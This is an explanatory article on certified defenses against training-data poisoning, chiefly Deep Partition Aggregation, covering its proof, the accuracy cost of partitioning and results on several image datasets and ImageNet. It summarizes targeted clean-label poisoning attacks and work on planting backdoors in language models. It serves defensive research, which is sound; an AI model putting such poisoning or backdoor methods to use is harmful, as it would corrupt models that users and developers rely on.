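# Accuracy loss from data partitioning, and data-efficient learners, in certified defenses against data poisoning

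## How voting over separate partitions certifies a prediction

In data poisoning, an attacker inserts, deletes or alters some of a machine-learning model's training samples so that the trained model behaves in a way the attacker has chosen. A certified defense is a training method that provably keeps the prediction for a given input the same as long as the attacker has changed no more than a stated number of training samples. One such defense splits the training set into separate parts, trains one classifier on each part, and lets the classifiers vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach the current state of the art among certified defenses against general poisoning. With more parts, the vote can withstand more poisoned samples, but each classifier has less data to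 learn from. Much of the research on these defenses concerns how much accuracy is lost this way and how much of it better learners can recover.

### An attack with a single image

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked a classifier that tells dogs from fish. They took an existing image network, froze every layer except the last, and retrained the last layer on 900 images of each class. The attacker picks one test image as the target, say a fish, and one ordinary picture of a dog. The attacker then alters the dog picture, too slightly for a person to notice, so that its internal representation in the network is close to that of the fish. A human labeler still correctly labels the picture as a dog. When the last layer learns to classify this picture as a dog, it also classifies the fish as a dog because their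 representations are close. Shafahi and colleagues ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different target and one poisoned image, and it succeeded every time. Overall test accuracy was 99.5% before the attack and fell by 0.2 percentage points on average.

The setting favored the attacker. The last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training images (1,801), so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer of a different network, they needed about 50 poisoned images and reached success rates of up to 60%. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) poisoned networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Slightly altering 0.1% of the training images was enough to make a network misclassify a chosen photograph. In their example, the altered images showed labrador retrievers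 and the misclassified photograph showed an otter.

Attacks like these are hard to notice afterwards because overall accuracy looks normal, as *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training sets, points out. A targeted attack affects only one input, and a backdoor attack affects only inputs that carry a trigger, such as a small patch in the image, which clean test data don't contain. Many defenses try to find and remove suspicious samples, but attackers who know the defense have repeatedly found ways around it. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) compares this history to a game of cat and mouse. A certificate avoids this problem because it covers every attack up to a given size, including attacks not yet invented.

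The certified attack size is a number of samples, not a percentage of the training set. There is some evidence that this is the right unit. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted backdoors in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number of malicious documents they needed hardly changed, although the training sets grew from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments).

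### What the attacker may change, and how to count it

In the general poisoning model, the attacker may insert or delete any samples. The attack size is the number of insertions and deletions that separate the clean training set from the poisoned one, which is the size of their symmetric difference. Altering a sample counts as two changes because it amounts to deleting the original and inserting the new version. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the same rule, adding the insertions, the deletions and twice the modifications. An attack of size 9 could therefore consist of nine inserted images, or of four altered images and one deletion.

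Label flipping is a weaker threat model in which the attacker may change labels but not images, and each changed label counts as one change. For example, a spammer can attack a filter by marking legitimate messages as spam and spam as legitimate. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) gives this example and introduced the first defense that certifies each individual prediction against poisoning. Earlier certified defenses bounded average performance over a test distribution, usually under assumptions about the data, and a determined attacker could still overturn a particular decision. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that the individual guarantee is the one that matters for a loan or a parole hearing.

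A flipped label counts as one change under the label-flipping model and as two under general poisoning. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) counts a modified sample as one change. It trains its classifiers on random subsamples that may overlap, and in practice its guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty. Numbers from two papers can be compared directly only if both papers count changes the same way.

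### Deep Partition Aggregation

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the voting defense that most later work builds on. This defense, DPA, needs a base learner (any method for training a classifier), a number of partitions k, and a hash function (a fixed rule that turns each sample into a whole number).

The defender assigns each sample to a partition by dividing its hash value by k and taking the remainder as the partition number. For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values as the hash. With k = 50, an image whose pixels sum to 401,267 leaves a remainder of 17 and goes to partition 17. The method produces k disjoint partitions of roughly equal size.

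The hash value must depend on the sample alone. If the defender instead assigned samples to partitions in turn, by their position in the file, one image inserted at the top would shift every later image by one place, and a single poisoned sample could disturb all k partitions. Under the hash rule, inserting, deleting or reordering other samples cannot move a sample to a different partition. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that the guarantee depends on this property. The samples need not be independent draws from one distribution, as long as no sample's partition depends on the value of another sample that the attacker might control.

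The certificate holds even if an attacker can choose a poisoned image's partition by adjusting its pixel sum, because the proof already allows the attacker to place every poisoned sample where it does the most damage. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) consider it a misunderstanding to think that choosing the partition this way is easy in general, and they offer a hash with random weights that is harder to manipulate.

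The base learner then trains one base classifier on each partition, using only that partition's samples. In SS-DPA, the version for label flipping, the images are trustworthy, so each base classifier may also use all of them without labels. Training has to be deterministic, meaning that the same set of samples always yields the same classifier. Neural network training normally isn't, because the result depends on the order of the samples and on random choices. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the samples within each partition and fix the random seed. They use the partition's number as the seed, because base classifiers with different seeds tend to make less similar mistakes. Chen and colleagues note that without this reproducibility, two training runs on identical clean data could disagree about an input, and a guarantee that poison will not change the prediction would have no clear meaning.

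To classify a new input x, DPA takes one vote from each of the k base classifiers and returns the class with the most votes, even if it lacks an absolute majority. If two classes tie, DPA returns the one with the smaller index in a numbering of the classes. This tie-breaking rule is arbitrary, but the defender must fix it in advance, and it can change the certificate by up to one sample.

### The certificate and its proof

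Let c be the winning class and n(c) its number of votes. For any other class d, let e(d) be 1 if d would win a tie against c, and 0 if it would lose. The certified radius of the input x is

ρ(x) = ⌊ ( n(c) − max [ n(d) + e(d) ] ) / 2 ⌋

where the maximum runs over all classes d other than c, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. In words, the radius is half the winner's lead over the runner-up, rounded down, after adding one vote to a runner-up that wins ties. Levine and Feizi prove that no attack of size ρ(x) or smaller can change the prediction for x.

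Inserting or deleting one sample changes exactly one partition, so an attack of size r changes at most r partitions. Deterministic training on the unchanged partitions produces the same base classifiers with the same votes, so at most r votes can differ. The winning class c therefore loses at most r votes, any rival gains at most r, and the lead shrinks by at most 2r. Class c still wins if n(c) − r is at least n(d) + r + e(d) for every rival d, and rearranging gives r ≤ ρ(x).

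If an ensemble with k = 50 has 30 base classifiers voting for "truck", 12 for "car", and 8 for other classes, "truck" leads "car" by 18 votes. If "truck" wins ties against "car", the radius is 18/2 = 9. In the worst case, nine poisoned samples change nine "truck" votes to "car" votes, and "truck" wins the resulting 21–21 tie. If "car" wins ties, the radius is (30 − 13)/2 = 8.5, rounded down to 8. In the worst case, eight poisoned samples leave "truck" ahead by 22 to 20, and a ninth creates a tie that "truck" loses.

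The same calculation works with shares of the vote. The vote gap is the winner's lead as a share of all k votes, here 18/50 or 36%. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) states that one poisoned sample reduces this gap by at most 2/k. With 50 partitions that is 4 percentage points, so nine poisoned samples cannot put the winner behind.

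The guarantee applies even though the defender has only the training set at hand, which may already contain poison, and counts the votes there. The number of insertions and deletions between two sets is the same in both directions, so if the unknown clean set is within distance ρ(x) of the set at hand, training on the clean set would have produced the same prediction. Wang and Feizi point out that the certificate also covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker adds a trigger to the input, assuming the trigger would fail against a model trained on clean data.

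The radius is a lower bound on the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs, and it is often pessimistic. The proof treats each base classifier as a black box and assumes that a single change to its partition gives the attacker complete control of its vote, but a real classifier may withstand several poisoned samples. The formula also ignores the 8 scattered votes in the example. Rezaei and colleagues use such votes by holding a run-off between the two leading classes, in which every base classifier must choose one of them. In their illustration with seven partitions, one poisoned sample could overturn the ordinary vote, but overturning the run-off takes at least two.

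### Why no radius can exceed k/2

The winner's lead is largest when it receives all k votes, so the radius can be at most k/2. With 50 partitions, even a unanimous vote certifies the prediction against at most 25 changes, or 24 if some other class would win a tie. Better base classifiers can bring the radius closer to k/2 but not above it.

Counting the votes more carefully would not help either. Under the black-box assumption, an attacker who can alter more than half of the partitions controls more than half of the votes, and so the result. Chen and colleagues show that voting ensembles in general cannot tolerate more poisoned samples than the smallest number that together reach more than half of the classifiers. In DPA each sample reaches one classifier, so that number is just over k/2. To certify larger attacks, the defender has to increase k or drop the black-box assumption about the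 base classifiers.

### How researchers measure the defense

A certified radius applies to a single input, so researchers summarize results for a whole test set, mainly with certified accuracy. Certified accuracy at a given attack size is the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least that size. If 6,000 of 10,000 test images meet both conditions for size 9, certified accuracy at size 9 is 60%. The definition requires correctness because the radius measures only stability. An ensemble can misclassify an image by a wide margin of votes, which makes the wrong answer very hard to change. Some papers, including that of Rezaei and colleagues, call certified accuracy the certified fraction.

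Certified accuracy can only stay level or fall as the attack size grows. At size zero, it equals the clean accuracy, which is the accuracy of the whole ensemble without poisoning. The median certified robustness is the attack size at which certified accuracy falls to 50%. Because attack sizes are whole numbers, certified accuracy usually drops from above 50% to below it without equaling 50% at any size, so a reported median may be one higher than the largest attack size at which half of the test set is still certified.

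Base-classifier accuracy is the average accuracy of the individual base classifiers. It is usually lower than clean accuracy, because voting cancels some of the individual errors. The more similar the errors are, the fewer it cancels. Levine and Feizi describe the two extremes. If the base classifiers erred independently, the ensemble would almost always be right wherever their accuracy exceeded 50%. If they all made the same errors, voting would add nothing. A drop in base-classifier accuracy therefore need not produce an equal drop in clean accuracy.

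The certified-accuracy curve is a lower bound on accuracy under any single attack, but it may be far too low. Levine and Feizi compute it as if the attacker could choose a new set of poisoned samples for each test input. At attack size 9, the calculation allows nine poisoned samples chosen to overturn the prediction for the first image, a different nine for the second, and so on through the test set. A real attacker poisons one training set, which is then used for every test input. The partitions whose votes decide one image may matter little for another, so a single attack of size 9 will often be unable to overturn every prediction that is individually vulnerable to nine changes. Chen and colleagues computed a tighter bound by considering how many predictions one attack can change at once. Finding the exact number is NP-hard (in general, no known method solves such problems quickly), so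 they divided the test set into small groups and added up the worst case for each. For someone who cares about one particular decision, Levine and Feizi's assumption is still appropriate, since an attacker might choose all the poisoned samples to change that decision.

### More partitions, less data for each

Splitting N training samples into k partitions leaves about N/k samples in each. With 50,000 training images, 50 partitions hold about 1,000 images each and the ceiling on the radius is 25. With 1,000 partitions the ceiling rises to 500, but each base classifier learns from only about 50 images. Gosch and colleagues therefore name the size of the training set as the main constraint on k. Raising the ceiling does not guarantee a larger radius for any given input. Apart from ties and rounding, the radius equals k times the vote gap, divided by two, and base classifiers with less data tend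 to make more mistakes and agree less. In the example with 50 partitions, a gap of 36% gave a radius of 9. With 250 partitions, the radius would be larger only if the gap stayed above about 7%.

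## The accuracy cost measured on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs

When Levine and Feizi introduced DPA, they measured the trade-off on three image datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) is smaller, with 39,209 training images, but has 43 classes.

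Every base classifier was a Network-in-Network, an image-recognition network from 2013. Levine and Feizi took the training settings from earlier work and made few changes. They left mirror-image copies out of the training data for MNIST and GTSRB, because a mirrored digit is no longer the same digit and some traffic signs are mirror images of others. They also rescaled the images in each partition with constants computed from that partition alone. The earlier code computed these constants from the whole training set, so one poisoned image could have influenced every base classifier, and the certificate would not have held.

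The table gives their results for DPA against general poisoning. The image counts are averages calculated from the size of each dataset.

| Dataset | Partitions (k) | Images per partition | Images per class in a partition | Base-classifier accuracy | Clean accuracy | Median certified robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 5 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 2 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
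| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 100 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 20 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 5 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 18 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 9 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Using more partitions lowered the accuracy of both the base classifiers and the ensemble on every dataset, while median certified robustness rose on MNIST and fell on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. On MNIST, when the number of partitions increased from 1,200 to 3,000, the average base classifier lost more than a third of its accuracy. The ensemble lost only 2.5 percentage points, and the median certified robustness rose from 448 to 509. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of partitions fivefold reduced the median from 9 to 5. With 1,000 partitions, the ensemble misclassified more than half of the test images even without poisoning, so certified accuracy was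 below 50% at every attack size. On GTSRB, doubling the number of partitions reduced the median from 20 to 4 and clean accuracy by 33 percentage points.

The best median is about 0.85% of the training set on MNIST (509 images) and about 0.02% on CIFAR-10 (nine images).

Splitting MNIST into 1,200 partitions or CIFAR-10 into 1,000 leaves each base classifier with about 50 training images. Both datasets have ten classes, and the base classifiers had the same architecture, but their average accuracy was 77% on MNIST's digits and 23% on CIFAR-10's photographs. Guessing would give 10% on either dataset. The accuracy loss is therefore hard to predict from the number of partitions without also knowing how much the base learner can learn from a small sample of that kind of data.

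Lighting accounts for part of the sharp drop on GTSRB, where the images range from bright to very dark. Levine and Feizi tried histogram equalization, a standard way to even out each image's brightness and contrast. With 50 partitions, it raised base-classifier accuracy from 73.9% to 81.0% and median certified robustness from 20 to 23. It helped much more with 100 partitions, although 50 still gave better results. Levine and Feizi's explanation is that a base classifier trained on only about nine images of a sign may have no examples of it in some lighting conditions.

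These differences are far larger than the measurement noise. Wang and colleagues reran five of the seven settings as a baseline for their own defense, which uses overlapping partitions to get larger certificates. Their clean accuracies were all within half a percentage point of the originals. Rezaei and colleagues trained the 50-partition CIFAR-10 ensemble 16 times, and certified accuracy at a given attack size had a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points.

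Partitioning also lowers accuracy outside image recognition. Gosch and colleagues applied it to Cora-ML, a citation network in which the task is to predict each scientific paper's subject. When they divided the known labels among 100 partitions, clean accuracy fell to just over 20%. When they divided the links instead, an ensemble with more than about 30 partitions did worse than a simple neural network that ignores the links. They restored clean accuracy to between 70% and 80% with semi-supervised learning, in which each classifier also learns from unlabeled data. If the attacker may poison both labels and links, the data become so sparse that about 10 partitions is typically the limit.

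### When more partitions increase the radius

The certified radius is roughly k times the vote gap, divided by two, but the gap itself also depends on k. The hash function spreads the samples roughly at random, so each partition resembles a random draw of n = N/k samples from the training set. With many partitions, the share of votes for a class is then close to the probability that the base learner, trained on n random samples, would choose that class. The gap for a given input is therefore mainly a function of n, written here as g(n):

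radius ≈ k · g(n) / 2 = N · g(n) / (2n)

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, derive that the radius grows in proportion to the size of the training set if the defender collects more data and keeps the partitions the same size. If the training set is fixed, the radius depends only on the ratio g(n)/n.

Doubling k halves n, so it increases the radius only if base classifiers trained on half the data keep more than half of the gap. In general, more partitions help as long as the gap shrinks more slowly than 1/k. Giving each classifier 1% less data allows about 1% more classifiers, which increases the radius if the gap shrinks by less than 1%. The radius is largest where 1% less data shrinks the gap by exactly 1%, which is where n · g′(n) / g(n) = 1.

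On a graph of the gap g(n) against n, the ratio g(n)/n is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the curve, so the best n is where that line is steepest. A typical curve stays near zero while n is too small to learn anything useful from, then rises steeply, and levels off as the gap approaches 1. The defender can give up a lot of data on the level part and lose little of the gap, but even a small reduction on the steep part removes much of it.

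The medians in the first table give a rough estimate of the gap for a typical test image. Solving the formula for the gap gives 2 × median / k. For CIFAR-10 this is 2 × 9 / 50 = 0.36 with 50 partitions and 2 × 5 / 250 = 0.04 with 250. The correct class has this lead over its closest rival on at least about half of the test images. The last column of the next table shows the average percentage by which the gap falls for each 1% loss of data over each interval. This is calculated as the logarithm of the factor by which the gap fell, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which k rose.

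| Dataset | Change in k | Change in median gap | Cost of 1% less data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 to 3,000 (× 2.5) | 0.75 to 0.34 (÷ 2.2) | 0.9% of the gap |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 to 250 (× 5) | 0.36 to 0.04 (÷ 9) | 1.4% of the gap |
| GTSRB | 50 to 100 (× 2) | 0.80 to 0.08 (÷ 10) | 3.3% of the gap |

On MNIST, the gap fell by less than 1% for each 1% increase in the number of partitions, so the radius grew even though the gap fell by more than half overall. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the gap fell by more than 1% for each 1% increase, and the radius shrank. The smallest gaps are imprecise because they are calculated from the median radius, which is a whole number. On GTSRB with 100 partitions, a median radius of 5 instead of 4 would have meant a gap of 0.10 instead of 0.08.

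Levine and Feizi tested too few values of k to show which one gives the largest median certified radius. For this learner on CIFAR-10, the best k is probably somewhere between 18 and 100. A certified radius can't exceed k/2, so no radius can reach 9 with fewer than 18 partitions. Chen and colleagues compared 50 and 100 partitions on CIFAR-10 with the same network architecture. Certified accuracy was higher with 50 partitions, at 58.6% versus 54.0% for attack size 5 and 47.1% versus 45.7% for size 10.

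### The best number of partitions depends on the attack

The median describes only one point on the certified-accuracy curve. Wang and colleagues' reruns give CIFAR-10 results at several attack sizes, and Rezaei and colleagues add a few more. An ensemble of 50 partitions certified 46.4% of test images at size 10, compared with 44.3% for 250 partitions. At size 20, 50 partitions certified 19.4% and 250 certified 34.0%. An ensemble of 50 cannot certify any images above size 25, while 250 partitions certified 25.8% at size 30 and 9.3% at size 60.

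This happens because images differ in difficulty. To certify a prediction against 20 changes, an ensemble of 50 classifiers needs a vote gap of 0.8, while one of 250 needs only 0.16. About a fifth of the test images reached a gap of 0.8 with 1,000 training images per classifier, and about a third reached 0.16 with 200. On easy images, the correct class keeps a clear lead even when the classifiers have little data, so these images benefit from more partitions. The hardest images lose their certificate or even the correct prediction. A defender who expects small attacks should therefore use fewer partitions than one who wants some protection against large attacks.

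The attack size at which 100 partitions start to certify more than 50 depends on the dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing, Chen and colleagues found that 100 partitions certified slightly less than 50 at attack size 5 (85.5% against 86.4%) and slightly more at size 10 (83.2% against 82.5%). On GTSRB, 50 partitions still certified far more than 100 at size 20 (49.1% against 22.8%), and 100 partitions did not certify more until about size 24, just below the ceiling of 25.

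In practice a defender may choose k by trying several values. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) does this with 20% of the training data poisoned. As k increased, overall accuracy fell and the targeted attack succeeded less often. The paper uses 15 partitions, which kept accuracy above 80% but still allowed some targeted misclassifications. The sweep tested one particular attack and did not measure certified accuracy. With 15 partitions, DPA can certify a prediction against at most seven changed samples, so the certificate did not cover an attack on a fifth of the data.

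### Why the ensemble is more accurate than its members

With 1,000 partitions on CIFAR-10, the average base classifier was right 23.2% of the time and the ensemble 44.5% of the time. The ensemble can be more accurate than its base classifiers because the correct class can win without a majority. Suppose 232 of the 1,000 classifiers vote for the correct class and the other 768 votes are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. Each wrong class then gets about 85 votes, so the correct class wins.

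The votes can't have looked like this on every image, because the ensemble misclassified more than half of the test set. On those images, a wrong class usually received more votes than the correct one. The base classifiers are trained on different images, but they tend to make similar mistakes because they share an architecture and a training method and all have very little data. For example, most of them may classify a photograph of a cat in an unusual pose as a dog.

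Adding more classifiers, each trained on the same number of samples n, would not remove these shared errors. The vote shares would move closer to the underlying probabilities, but the ensemble would still be wrong on every image for which such a classifier's most likely prediction is wrong. The errors on MNIST must have been much more scattered, because voting raised accuracy from 49.5% to 93.4% with 3,000 partitions.

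The similarity of the errors also depends on the random seeds. Levine and Feizi trained each ensemble twice, once with the same seed for every partition and once with a different seed for each. Different seeds raised clean accuracy in all seven DPA settings, by 0.02 to 0.92 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 partitions, clean accuracy rose from 43.96% to 44.52% while base-classifier accuracy barely changed (23.14% and 23.20%). The effect was clearest for SS-DPA, the label-flipping version, on MNIST with 3,000 partitions, where different seeds raised clean accuracy from 91.6% to 93.9% even though base-classifier accuracy fell from 59.3% to 57.7%.

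Surprisingly, a shared seed matters even though the classifiers have no training images in common. Levine and Feizi suggest that the cause may be random cropping, an augmentation that the seed controls. With so few images per partition, the same sequence of crops could bias every classifier in the same direction. The effect is small and did not consistently improve the certificates. For DPA, the median certified robustness rose in some settings and fell in others, but never by more than five samples.

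Training noise also causes some wrong votes, and a defender can reduce this noise without more data. Rezaei and colleagues tested a variant of DPA, suggested by an anonymous reviewer, that trains several networks with different seeds on the same partition and averages their outputs into one vote. A poisoned sample can still change only one vote, so the usual certificate applies. Using 16 networks per partition requires 16 times as much training. On CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, it raised certified accuracy from 46.4% to 50.9% at attack size 10 and from 19.4% to 26.0% at size 20. On MNIST with 1,200 partitions, certified accuracy rose from 32.4% to 41.3% at size 500. Some of the accuracy loss in the original experiments therefore came from unstable training on small samples rather than from a lack of information in them.

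### The same trade-off in bagging

The bagging defense of Jia and colleagues, which uses random subsamples instead of partitions, has the same trade-off. For each base classifier, the defender draws s images from the whole training set, with replacement. The subsample size s controls the trade-off, as n does in DPA. The number of base classifiers, 1,000 by default, mainly affects how precisely the defender can estimate the vote gap. Jia and colleagues found that a larger s gave higher accuracy without poisoning, but certified accuracy then dropped faster as the number of poisoned images grew, because a larger subsample is more likely to contain a poisoned image.

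For an attack that only alters existing images, their certified radius is, apart from negligible correction terms,

r = ⌈ N · (1 − (1 − g/2)^(1/s)) − 1 ⌉

where g is the estimated gap between the two most likely classes and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. When g is small, this is close to N · g / (2s), which is the DPA approximation with s in place of n. The maximum, for a unanimous vote, is about 0.69 · N / s. Jia and colleagues used s = 30 for MNIST and s = 500 for CIFAR-10 by default. The formula then allows a radius of at most about 1,370 on MNIST and 69 on CIFAR-10, and slightly less in practice because 1,000 classifiers give only an estimate of the gap.

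Random subsamples and disjoint partitions give similar formulas because overlap hardly matters when the samples are small. In Levine and Feizi's example, which has 60,000 training images, 50 labels per classifier and 200 flipped labels, an average of 15.4% of the classifiers would receive at least one flipped label with random subsets, compared with at most 16.7% with disjoint partitions.

On MNIST with s = 100, bagging certified 91.1% of test images against 100 poisoned images. How DPA compares depends on the attack, because the two defenses count altered images differently. In Wang and colleagues' rerun with 1,200 partitions, DPA certified 92.1% of images against 100 insertions but 86.5% against 100 alterations, which DPA counts as an attack of size 200. On CIFAR-10, they report that DPA certified more than 46% of images at 10 poisoned samples and about 34% at 20, if the defender picks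 the better k for each. Methods based on random subsamples certified less than 40% and less than 25%, and their guarantees also had a 0.1% chance of error. The threat models differ somewhat, but all of these methods cover insertions, which Wang and colleagues consider the most practical attack.

Chen and colleagues varied the size and number of the training subsets in a version of bagging that assigns images by hash values, and measured how many test predictions a single attack provably cannot change. This number was highest when the subset size times the number of subsets equaled the size of the training set, as in DPA. Smaller or fewer subsets leave some data unused, and if the subsets are larger or there are more of them, a poisoned image reaches more than one classifier.

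Much larger samples would be better for accuracy, because voting cancels random errors but not systematic ones, and systematic errors grow as the samples shrink. Levine and Feizi cite a 2003 recommendation by the statistician Peter Bühlmann to train each member of an ensemble on half of the training set. On CIFAR-10 that would be 25,000 images per classifier, compared with 1,000 in DPA with 50 partitions. Samples that large are almost useless for certification, however, because each poisoned image would reach about half of the classifiers. With s = N/2, Jia and colleagues' formula certifies even a unanimous vote against only one altered image.

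## The accuracy cost at ImageNet scale

Levine and Feizi's datasets have at most 60,000 training images. Wang and Feizi tested whether a much larger dataset can be split many times without losing much accuracy. They used ImageNet64×64, a copy of ImageNet with every picture shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. It has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, and 50,000 test images.

The dataset is about 25 times as large as CIFAR-10 but has 100 times as many classes, so it has fewer images per class (about 1,281 compared with 5,000). With 16 partitions, each base classifier trains on about 80,000 images, more than all of CIFAR-10, but only about 80 per class. The images are also small, which makes the task harder.

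Each network is a version of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image-recognition network, and trains for 20 passes over its data. Wang and Feizi assigned images to partitions with their randomly weighted hash. Two different images almost never share a hash value, so the defender can sort the images by hash value before training, which is faster than comparing them pixel by pixel.

The table gives the ensemble's accuracy without poisoning. Top-5 accuracy, for example, is the share of test images whose correct class is among the ensemble's five guesses. The ensemble makes these guesses by having each base classifier vote for its five most likely classes, then returning the five with the most votes. The last column gives the certified radius of a unanimous vote, calculated from the DPA formula.

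| Partitions (k) | Images per class in a partition | Top-1 | Top-5 | Top-20 | Top-100 | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (single model) | 1,281 | 52.5% | 76.6% | 89.1% | 97.0% | 0 |
| 3 | 427 | 35.9% | 60.4% | 78.1% | 92.7% | 1 |
| 4 | 320 | 32.1% | 56.5% | 76.0% | 92.0% | 1 (2 for one class) |
| 7 | 183 | 26.0% | 49.2% | 69.4% | 88.7% | 3 |
| 9 | 142 | 23.6% | 45.6% | 66.2% | 86.9% | 4 |
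| 16 | 80 | 18.3% | 38.1% | 59.2% | 83.2% | 7 (8 for one class) |

Splitting the data into three partitions reduced top-1 accuracy by almost a third, and 16 partitions reduced it by almost two thirds. Top-100 accuracy fell much less, and with 16 partitions the ensemble kept 86% of it. A classifier can often include the correct class among 100 guesses by recognizing the general kind of object. For instance, ImageNet has more than 100 dog breeds, and images of every breed help a network learn what dogs look like. But to identify the breed, the network must learn details that appear in only about 80 of its training images.

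Wang and Feizi use top-n accuracy as a stand-in for tasks of different difficulty, and they describe the top-100 losses as fairly marginal. That is true in percentage points, but the error rate rose more than fivefold, from 3.0% to 16.8%. A list of 100 guesses also has little practical use in itself. The result suggests that partitioning would reduce accuracy less on a large dataset with a few broad classes, but Wang and Feizi did not train on one.

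### What 16 partitions can certify

In return for this loss, 16 partitions can certify a prediction against at most eight poisoned samples, or 0.0006% of the training set. The maximum is eight only for class 0, which wins every tie. For the other 999 classes, a unanimous vote certifies the prediction against only seven poisoned samples.

Wang and Feizi did not report certified accuracy, but it can't exceed clean accuracy, so with 16 partitions it is at most 18.3% at any attack size. None of the ensembles has a median certified robustness, because even the one with three partitions misclassifies more than half of the test images without any poison.

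The limit is lower for large attacks. A single network trained on a sixteenth of the data classified 10.9% of test images correctly. If the 16 base classifiers are about equally accurate, the correct class receives an average of 1.75 votes per image. A certificate against seven changes requires at least 15 votes for the winning class. The correct class can receive that many votes on at most about 12% of test images, because a larger share would push the average above 1.75.

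As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published certified accuracy for a partition defense on a dataset as large as ImageNet. The nearest result comes from *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, in which Ghitu and Wicker (2026) fine-tuned a language model with about a billion parameters to choose the right software tool for a request. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 partitions of 100. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. In the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the ensemble switch to another valid tool call.

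The radius is almost as large as 500 partitions allow, but it covers only the fine-tuning examples and applies to wrong answers as well as right ones. The base classifiers all start from the same pretrained model, so they need to learn much less from their 100 examples than Wang and Feizi's networks, which are trained from scratch. Ghitu and Wicker also divided a dataset of human preferences into 20 partitions. Ordinary DPA then guaranteed the first token of a response against nine changes for 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the language model.

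*Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) uses no partitions. It cleans the training images with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. Test accuracy hardly falls, but the certificate covers only small alterations to images that keep their correct labels, not the insertion of arbitrary images.

### Narrower networks and the cost of computing

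In earlier experiments, every base classifier used the same architecture regardless of the number of partitions. Training them took no more compute than training a single model, because each image went to only one base classifier. Prediction took k times as much compute, because all k base classifiers had to process every new input.

A network that learns from a small part of the data may not need to be so large, so Wang and Feizi divide the width of each layer by √k. The width is the number of filters, each of which detects one kind of pattern in the layer's input. The computation in most layers is proportional to the number of filters times the number of input channels, which are the outputs of the previous layer's filters. Dividing the width by √k divides both numbers by √k. Each base classifier therefore needs about 1/k of the original computation, and k of them together need about as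 much computation per prediction as the original network.

The first and last layers do not follow this rule, because the first always has three input channels, for red, green and blue, and the last always has 1,000 outputs, one for each class. Their computation is therefore proportional to the width. With 16 partitions, each network has a quarter of the original width, so these two layers need a quarter of the original computation in each network and four times the original computation across the ensemble.

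Wang and Feizi measured the following times on a single graphics processor (GPU). The prediction time is for all 50,000 test images, in batches of 512.

| Partitions (k) | Network width | Total training time | Training time per network | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 5.3 hours | 5.3 hours | 13.6 s |
| 3 | 74 | 3.7 hours | 1.2 hours | 26.6 s |
| 4 | 64 | 3.3 hours | 0.8 hours | 29.9 s |
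| 7 | 48 | 3.0 hours | 0.4 hours | 44.7 s |
| 9 | 42 | 2.9 hours | 0.3 hours | 56.0 s |
| 16 | 32 | 2.9 hours | 0.2 hours | 77.9 s |

Every ensemble took less time to train than the single model. Prediction with 16 partitions took 5.7 times as long as with one network. Wang and Feizi attribute the extra time to layers whose computation is proportional to width, and expect it to be smaller with fewer classes.

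Those layers cannot be the whole explanation. Even if every layer's computation were proportional to width, 16 partitions would take about 1.3 hours to train and 54 seconds to predict. Some of the time must go to work that does not shrink with the network, such as loading images or starting each operation on the GPU. The effect of batch size supports this. With batches of 128 images instead of 512, the single network needed only about a second more, but the 16 small ones needed 119 seconds instead of 78.

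The number of base classifiers matters much more for language models, which produce text one token at a time. Ghitu and Wicker's 500 models took 150 seconds per response when run one after another on one GPU, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Running them in parallel would bring the time back to 0.3 seconds but require far more hardware.

### Less data costs more than smaller networks

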